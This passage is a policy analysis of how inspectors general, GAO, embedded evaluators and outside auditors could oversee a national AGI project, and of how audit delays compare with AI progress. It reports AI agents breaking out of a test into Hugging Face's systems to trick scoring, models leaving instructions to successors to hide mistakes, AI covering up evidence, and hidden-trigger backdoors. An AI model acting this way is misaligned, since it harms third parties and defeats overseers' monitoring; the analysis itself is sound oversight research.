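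That office has had unusual management problems, so its figures may not be typical. But the DoD IG, which would be more likely to oversee a secret AI project, has also been slow. Its investigations of reprisals against military and contractor whistleblowers averaged 394 days in 2017 and 541 days in 2018, according to Whistleblower Network News. About 85% of all investigations it closed in 2018 missed their timeliness goals.

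Reviews of secret programs have taken about as long. The Trailblazer auditors worked for 13 months and took another seven to finish their report, and the CIA IG's review of detention took 16 months. Christopher Fox's office once waited 16 months to interview a contractor.

A security review can then delay publication. GAO studied how long the Defense Department took to check GAO's draft reports for sensitive information. When the department missed an extended deadline, it took another 126 days on average. This "average" appears from the figures to cover a single report, so it shows only that a long delay is possible.

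### What could change in 16 months

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need to do them. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a similar figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

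At that rate, the length grows 16-fold during a 16-month review, doubling four times. Suppose an IG opens a review in March 2027 of a model that can do a week's work on its own. When the IG reports in July 2028, the newest models could do 16 weeks' work. Even if the IG described the first model perfectly, readers would learn little from the report about what the project was running by then.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the length doubled every seven months, it would grow only about fivefold during the same review. The measure is also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities in question are getting harder to measure. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

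A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as dangerous or as hard to audit. The tests mostly use tasks with a clear right answer, such as fixing software, and a model that does well on them may still struggle with messier work.

Another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used a different measure and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at close to twice its earlier pace. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement.

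The number of new models may matter more to an auditor than either measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If an IG took 16 months to audit a project working at that pace, the project would have trained many newer models by the time the audit ended.

### Decisions a late audit can and can't correct

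A late audit can still be useful if the agency can reverse a decision or is likely to repeat it. In December 2024, for example, the DoD Office of Inspector General published an audit of a Navy promotion program that covered shipyard employees hired in 2016. Eight years after the hiring, the Navy could still work out which employees the mistake had affected and what it meant for their pay.

| Decision in an AI project | What a late audit could still achieve | What it could not undo |
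|---|---|---|
| Awarding a contract improperly | The agency could recover money or choose another supplier | Work the company had already done |
| Keeping poor test records | Managers could start keeping better ones | The loss of the missing records |
| Skipping containment tests before each training run | Managers could run the tests in future | Any escape that had already happened |
| Releasing a model's weights | The agency could hold back the next model | Copies other people had downloaded |
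| Failing to prevent the theft of a model | The agency could improve security | The thief's possession of the model |
| Using an unreliable model in a military operation | Commanders could stop using it | Deaths or damage in the operation |
| Training a model that contains a hidden instruction | Staff could delete or retrain the model | Anything the model had already done |

Releasing a model publicly is the clearest case of a decision an agency can't reverse. Officials can switch off a model that runs only on the government's computers, but once other people have downloaded its weights, "it can't be taken back," according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The article cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that could generate child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

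A hidden instruction is a less clear-cut case. Someone could train a model to behave normally in tests but do something harmful when it sees a particular phrase. If auditors found the instruction while the model was still in the laboratory, staff could fix the problem. But a long audit would give the model more time to write software for other projects or produce training data for its successors, which might inherit the problem.

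Something similar has already happened by accident at OpenAI. The company found that, during training, one of its models had left instructions telling later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behavior from users, according to a Russian news report, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

A late audit would probably still be worthwhile in the earlier example of the engineer whose managers skipped two containment tests. The audit couldn't reverse an escape, but most training runs don't end in one, and managers who skipped two tests to save time would probably skip more if nobody objected.

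### When the rules themselves are inadequate

Even a fast audit can miss a danger if the auditor only checks whether staff followed the rules. An auditor needs a standard to judge a program against, and usually starts with the agency's own. If a project's rules require one containment test and the staff ran it, the project passes the audit, even if the test could no longer detect a dangerous model.

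This is more likely in AI than in most fields because the technology can change faster than the rules. Suppose officials wrote the test in 2026 to check whether one model could escape its computers on its own. By 2028, the project might run a thousand copies that can send each other messages. Staff could run the test exactly as required and never check whether the copies could escape by working together.

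A reviewer can avoid this problem by judging the reasoning behind the rules. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automating its own research were low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The case relied partly on a survey of how employees used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

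An IG may do the same thing, since IGs can report serious "deficiencies" as well as broken rules. But managers could more easily dismiss a finding of deficiency as a difference of opinion than deny that they had skipped a required test.

### Deterrence, logs and early warnings

Defenders of IGs can reply that an audit may influence a decision long before it is published. The DoD Office of Inspector General says its audits are meant to "detect and deter" fraud, waste and abuse. A manager who expects an auditor to compare the dates of training runs and tests has a good reason not to skip a test, even if the auditor won't arrive for two years.

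Deterrence works best on people who know they are breaking a rule and expect to be caught, and does much less to prevent honest mistakes. It would also be weaker in a secret project if managers thought that the IG didn't know about the project, that the agency head would stop the audit, or that they would change jobs before the report came out. The CIA IG's review did not deter the most intensive waterboarding, although the interrogators probably believed they had legal approval.

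An auditor who arrives late can also reconstruct what happened if the project has kept good logs. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. But AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, may be able to alter the logs. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

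An IG can issue a warning before finishing an audit. The DoD Office of Inspector General publishes "management advisories" alongside its full audits, including one on information security in May 2024. For a more serious problem, an IG can send Congress a seven-day letter. But an IG has to discover a problem before warning about it, and can decide to issue fewer warnings, as Cheryl Mason did at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

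An IG can also start an audit before a program ends. The Trailblazer audit started during development, and an equally early audit of an AI project could find a weak test before the project's most important training runs.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, is a useful test of how quickly an outside review can happen. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its AI agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how to trick the test's scoring software. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

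| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | The main part of the attack began | 0 |
| July 11–13 | The attack reached its peak | 3–5 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible | 8 |
| July 19 | An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert | 11 |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | 12 |
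| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility | 13 |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published theirs | 49 |

The outside researchers finished their report 37 days after OpenAI found the cause. That is very fast by an IG's standards, but it was far too slow to affect the attack. The agents gained broad control over parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Only a person or automated software watching the agents at the time could have stopped them.

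OpenAI itself didn't realize what its agents had done until a week after the attack peaked. On July 17, still unaware, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI later promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolved it, CyberScoop reported. An IG can't react that quickly, but could check whether the alerts worked and whether staff had ignored any.

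The threat of a later audit might not have made much difference either. OpenAI's staff don't appear to have known about the attack while it was happening, so they had no decision to reconsider. OpenAI (2026) also said it had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. An auditor who only checked whether staff had followed the test plan might have found nothing wrong with this.

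The outside researchers could work quickly because OpenAI cooperated. It gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand."

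OpenAI also asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. The article that quoted him, Fortune (2026), called for a regulator with the power to compel evidence. An IG already has much of that power over a government project and could look further back without the managers' permission, but would probably lose time getting staff read in.

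Quick reports are also more likely to contain mistakes. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a detailed account in late July and later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack, the data involved and, in part, who had done what. An IG who issued an early warning would have to accept the same risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

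Researchers who work inside a company could find problems earlier than an auditor who arrives afterward. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company computers and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish.

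These terms were better for evaluators than the ones the companies had first wanted. As late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

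OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, but The Geek reported that day that it was still unknown when all of them would start. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's safety tests, METR will examine one large training run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

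Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the work but objected that none of the four organizations would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An IG would normally ask that kind of question first.

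Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell has an interest in selling more security services, but the Hugging Face researchers also had more material than they could read.

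METR's earlier study at Anthropic gives some idea of how fast an outside group can work when it has good access. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research and published its report a week later, on November 5. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

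Even that kind of access didn't remove the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same day, assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks later, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

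Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay by raising a concern with the company while a model is still in training. But the published terms mainly cover what evaluators may see and publish, so evaluators would still depend on managers to act. If managers did nothing, METR could tell the public, an option that an evaluator inside a compartmented government program would not have.

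## What would strengthen inspector general oversight of a national AGI project?

Congress could give an inspector general (IG) much better access to a national AGI project than current law guarantees, but it would be much harder to protect that IG from a president who wants to replace them. The most useful changes are therefore those that would still matter after a dismissal, such as keeping logs that nobody can delete and withholding part of the project's funding until an IG submits a report.

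### The debate about an AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the U.S. government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Much of the later debate has been about who would control such a project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, warned that a few leaders with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to seize power. Forethought's work on whether the West should have a single AGI project also warned that a merged project would have no comparable Western rival to check it.

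An IG could partly make up for the lack of a rival, but only with good access to the project. Congress has the most influence before it provides the money, so the assessment that the House amendment text of June 2026 called for would be a good time to settle the IG's role.

Recent reform proposals mostly concern IGs in general. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), for example, offer theirs to start a discussion about the future of federal, state and local IGs. An AGI project would need additional rules.

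### A special IG for the project

A special IG oversees one subject for a limited time, across all the agencies involved. Congress created one in 2008 for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, and others for the bank bailout and for pandemic lending. None is operating now, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A law could give a special IG authority over all the federal money, staff and computers that an AGI project uses. If the CIA sponsored a model at an Energy Department laboratory and managers skipped the containment tests, that one office could examine the CIA's instructions, the laboratory's contract and the test records. Earlier special IGs had to report every quarter, twice as often as most IGs, and include a detailed statement of spending.

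A new office would need time to hire staff and get them access to classified information. Congress could start faster by putting an existing IG in charge. For certain overseas military operations, the chair of CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, designates the IG of the Defense Department, the State Department or the U.S. Agency for International Development as the lead IG, who coordinates the work of all three. A lead IG for AI would have experienced staff from the start, but each participating IG would still have limited jurisdiction and an agency head who might stop the work.

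This model also needs someone to choose the lead IG. In July 2026, 15 former IGs, including Roth, Dahl and Fong, urged Congress to reject H.R. 9725, which would abolish CIGIE.

A special IG would still be part of the executive branch. During his first term, Trump asserted that the special IG for pandemic recovery could not report obstruction to Congress without "presidential supervision," according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* A single office would also be easier to capture than several, since the president would need to replace only one person. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the existing IGs keep their jurisdiction, though some work would be duplicated.

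### Access from the first day

To avoid long waits for access like those over the NSA's 2001 surveillance program, Congress could require the head of an AGI project to notify the IG before spending any money. The law could also require officials to read in the IG, the deputy IG and a fixed number of auditors and technical specialists on the day the project begins. Security staff would still check their backgrounds, but the project's managers would have no say in choosing them.

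Part of this procedure already exists. The defense committees get advance notice of new special access programs, and with a very short amendment Congress could add the DoD IG as a recipient.

The risk to secrecy from adding IG staff depends on the size of the project. Ten extra people would hardly matter in a project with 2,000 staff, but they would increase the number of people in a 20-person compartment by half. The IG could send fewer people into the smallest compartments and add more if they found a problem.

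Presidents claim constitutional authority to decide who sees national security secrets. A president could sign a law setting a deadline for the inspector general's staff to get access, then tell officials to treat the deadline as a request. The rule would be stronger if the project could not spend its money until the inspector general had confirmed in writing that the staff had access.

### A narrower power to stop audits

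Agency heads would probably resist losing their power to stop audits, and they sometimes have real secrets to protect. Congress could instead let the official in charge of an AGI project postpone a particular step, such as an interview or the publication of a report, for up to 30 days at a time. The official would have to name the harm the delay would prevent, and the IG would tell Congress the same day. During a delay, auditors who already had access could continue to check whether the staff had run the required tests.

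Attorney General Janet Reno's 1998 order would have fit this rule fairly well, since it only delayed publication and Congress heard about it the same day. If the head of the project had personally approved the decision under review, Congress could also require a different official to decide.

Immediate notice would sometimes bring Congress into disputes that the IG and the agency could have settled in a few days. But the reform's main weakness is that officials can obstruct an IG without using the formal power, as the Homeland Security IG complained in 2026. To address this, Congress could treat any refusal that lasts more than seven days as a formal prohibition, with the same duty to explain it.

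Telling Congress can also be risky for the IG. In June 2025, Trump replaced the Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, less than two weeks after she told Congress about denials and delays, as Just Security recounts. In his letter, Trump cited the "changed priorities" of his administration. This doesn't prove that her report caused the removal, but other acting IGs would have noticed the timing.

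### Technical staff and protected logs

An auditor investigating the skipped containment tests would need good records and someone who could judge whether the tests were useful. Congress could require the project to log every large training run, safety test and action by an AI agent, and keep the logs for ten years. The project's computers could automatically copy the logs to separate storage that neither the staff nor the AI agents could alter.

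The IG's staff could then search the logs themselves instead of asking managers for extracts. IGs can already retrieve files directly from agencies' cloud systems, according to Just Security. A second copy of the logs would need very strong security, since it would contain many of the project's secrets and give thieves another target.

Sharing technical specialists might be easier than hiring a full team for each office. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of IGs, built up data analysis capacity that could help other IG offices. In 2025, Congress extended the committee's life to 2034 and gave it more money. A similar group could employ people who know how to test AI models and lend them to the IG for the AGI project.

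These specialists could become too closely involved in the project. If they designed its containment tests, for example, they would take on the kind of operating role that the Inspector General Act forbids agencies to give an IG.

A former chair of CIGIE argues in *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, published in The Daily Beast, that two of Trump's appointees appear to have ignored that boundary. The IG at the Department of Health and Human Services threatened states' Medicaid funding, and the Labor Department's IG joined the acting secretary in demanding that financial institutions freeze nearly $1 billion. The former chair objected to IGs helping to carry out policies they might later have to review, not to fighting fraud. In an AGI project, the IG's specialists could repeat a test to check its result, while the project's own staff remained responsible for testing.

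### A protected budget

The IC IG, the CIA IG and the IGs of the cabinet departments have separate appropriations accounts, which make it harder for an agency to spend the IG's money on something else. IGs appointed by an agency head, such as the one at the Defense Intelligence Agency, usually draw their money from the agency's own account. The Congressional Research Service notes that the laws creating earlier special IGs did not explicitly require a separate account, so Congress would need to add that requirement for an AGI project.

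Congress could also set the IG's budget as a share of the project's spending. At half a percent, the IG for a project that spent $20 billion a year would receive $100 million a year. Some of that money might go unused if the IG could not find enough qualified people.

But a separate account doesn't guarantee the money, because the White House budget office could withhold it, as it did with CIGIE's in 2025. Allison Lerner, a former CIGIE leader, has recommended a dedicated appropriation for the council, according to *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026). The council would then no longer rely mainly on contributions from IG offices, but the budget office could still try to withhold the money. An AGI project's IG would be safer if the project's own money became available only when the IG's did.

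### Making the project's money wait for a report

Congress could fund the project in stages and bar it from starting each new stage until the IG has reported. For example, Congress could provide $5 billion for computers and staff, then release another $5 billion after the IG reports whether the project ran its containment tests before each large training run.

Congress has used its control of funding to support IGs before. According to Just Security, it used the funding of the Commerce Department's general counsel to pressure the department, which then gave its IG records it had threatened to withhold. The 2015 ban on spending money to deny records to the Justice Department's IG worked less well, partly because the department's lawyers found it unclear. A law for an AGI project would have to state exactly which questions the report must answer and which spending must wait for it.

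The law should require the IG to report on the project, but the project should not need a favorable report to proceed. If it needed the IG's approval, the IG would be helping to run it and would have a reason to defend that approval later. An IG who only had to report would leave the agency head and Congress to decide whether the results were good enough.

A full audit could delay the project for more than a year, but comparing the dates of training runs with the test records might take only a few weeks. Congress could give the IG 30 days. If the IG missed the deadline, the project could spend the money once the IG had explained the delay to the committees. This would prevent an IG from stopping the work by doing nothing.

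Supporters of the project would probably object that even a month's delay matters in a race with China. Congress could let the president waive the wait in an emergency, with notice to the committees. The waiver would have to be narrow, though, because a president who believed the country was in a race might regard every training run as an emergency.

The president might also challenge the spending condition itself. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (2026) argues that three little-noticed Supreme Court orders point to a coming dispute over who controls federal spending. Still, a president would challenge Congress more openly by spending money it had forbidden him to spend than by leaving money unspent. Officials who knowingly overspend can also face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, so some might refuse to spend the money.

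### What would survive the IG's dismissal?

Most of these options don't depend on limiting the president's power to remove officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still create and reorganize agencies, require Senate consent for appointments and set agency procedures after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The table sorts the options on the assumption that courts continue to accept such rules.

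| Option | Could Congress still impose it after *Slaughter*? | What would remain if the president dismissed the IG? |
|---|---|---|
| Special IG | Probably, but a requirement of cause for removal would be vulnerable | The office and its open cases, under a new head |
| Access from the first day | Probably, though the president might claim control over access to secrets | A deputy and staff who already know the project |
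| Narrower power to stop audits | Probably, since Congress wrote the current power | Little, if the new IG doesn't want to audit |
| Technical staff and protected logs | Yes | The logs, and the staff unless the new IG removes them |
| Protected budget | Yes | The money, which the new IG would control |
| Money that waits for a report | Probably, through Congress's control of spending | The spending limit, until the new IG sends a report |

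The last row has a serious weakness, because a loyal new IG could release the money by sending an empty report. Congress could make this harder by requiring that the report include the test dates and results, and that the committees receive a copy of the underlying logs.

Congress could also limit who may replace an inspector general. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote in Lawfare (2025) that the notice rule for removing inspectors general was probably unconstitutional but that the 2022 limits on replacements were valid. He thought the limits would make it hard, though not impossible, to put loyalists in charge. He wrote this before *Slaughter*, which did not directly decide the question.

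Those limits mainly concern acting IGs, so a president can still nominate an ally to the permanent post. Senator Tammy Duckworth's Inspector General's Independence Act would bar presidents from nominating anyone who has served as a political appointee in their own administration, Good Morning America reported. It could have ruled out Cheryl Mason, the former adviser who became the Veterans Affairs IG. The bill would also exclude some capable people, and a president could argue that it interferes with his power to choose nominees.

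According to Newhouse, former CIGIE leaders have discussed automatically cutting an agency's funding if a president improperly fires its IG, and the perverse incentive this might create. A president who wanted to shrink an agency might fire its IG to trigger the cut. The idea could work better for an AGI project that the president wants to expand. But the cut should apply only to funding for new training runs, because losing the staff who guard and monitor existing models would make the project more dangerous.

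Congress could go further and forbid large training runs while there is no Senate-confirmed IG. The Congressional Research Service warns that a similar rule, which bars a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, may prevent an agency from acting quickly or at all. Under a ban on training runs, a Senate majority that opposed the AGI project could stop it by refusing to confirm an IG. IG vacancies were also persistently high in 2025 and 2026, so the project might stop for reasons unrelated to safety.

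Another argument reported by Newhouse draws on *Trump v. Cook*, in which the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition," according to the Congressional Research Service. IGs would have trouble making the same claim, since Congress created most of their offices in the 1970s or later.

Any of these laws would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress put its 2022 IG protections in the annual defense authorization law, which presidents rarely want to veto. A law that funds an AGI project would give Congress a similar opportunity, because the president would have to accept the conditions to get the money. Congress would then have to enforce those conditions. Executive Functions describes IGs' independence as partly cultural and says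 Congress has often been the one to defend it.

### The Government Accountability Office as a substitute

GAO, Congress's audit agency, has much better protection from the president than any IG. Congress created it in 1921, partly because members worried about the executive branch auditing itself. The Comptroller General, who leads GAO, serves a single 15-year term. The president appoints the Comptroller General after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, but can't fire the Comptroller General without Congress. Removal for cause requires a joint resolution of Congress after notice and a hearing.

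Just Security suggests moving IGs into the legislative branch too, perhaps with GAO coordinating their work. The agency head would then no longer supervise them, but they could lose their direct access to agency records. They might also have to give up the power to make arrests and carry out search warrants, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to an officer it can remove.

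Access would be the biggest problem if an intelligence agency ran the AGI project. GAO has had limited access to such agencies, and under the U.S. Code it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. If the CIA refused to hand over records of containment tests, GAO would have to rely on Congress to pressure the agency. An IG has a stronger legal claim to the records, although the CIA director could stop the IG's audit.

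GAO could therefore be a useful backup. Congress could require the project to give GAO access to the protected logs, and have GAO write the required report if the IG's post became vacant. Congress would need to word the law carefully, because in *Bowsher* the Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General determine budget cuts the president had to make. A rule that only required GAO to deliver a report, whatever it concluded, would be safer than one that let GAO approve the next stage of spending.

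### Outside auditors under the White House accord

In the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors. These auditors could examine work that an IG would have trouble reaching, such as safety tests a company ran before it signed a government contract. They might also know more about AI than most IG staff, and the president, who can fire an IG, could not fire them.

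Companies choose and pay their auditors. These auditors can't subpoena a former engineer and have no automatic right to enter a classified program. If an auditor found that managers had skipped two containment tests, the finding might go no further than the company unless the contract or a law required disclosure. If the arrangement were voluntary, the company could also leave it.

The government could make the auditors more useful by requiring, in its contracts for a national AGI project, that each company give the IG its auditor's full reports and working papers, including those from before the contract. The IG could then use subpoenas and interviews to follow up on problems the auditor had found. This would help only with the company's part of the work. If government staff ran the model at a national laboratory, the company's auditor would need the government's permission even to see it.
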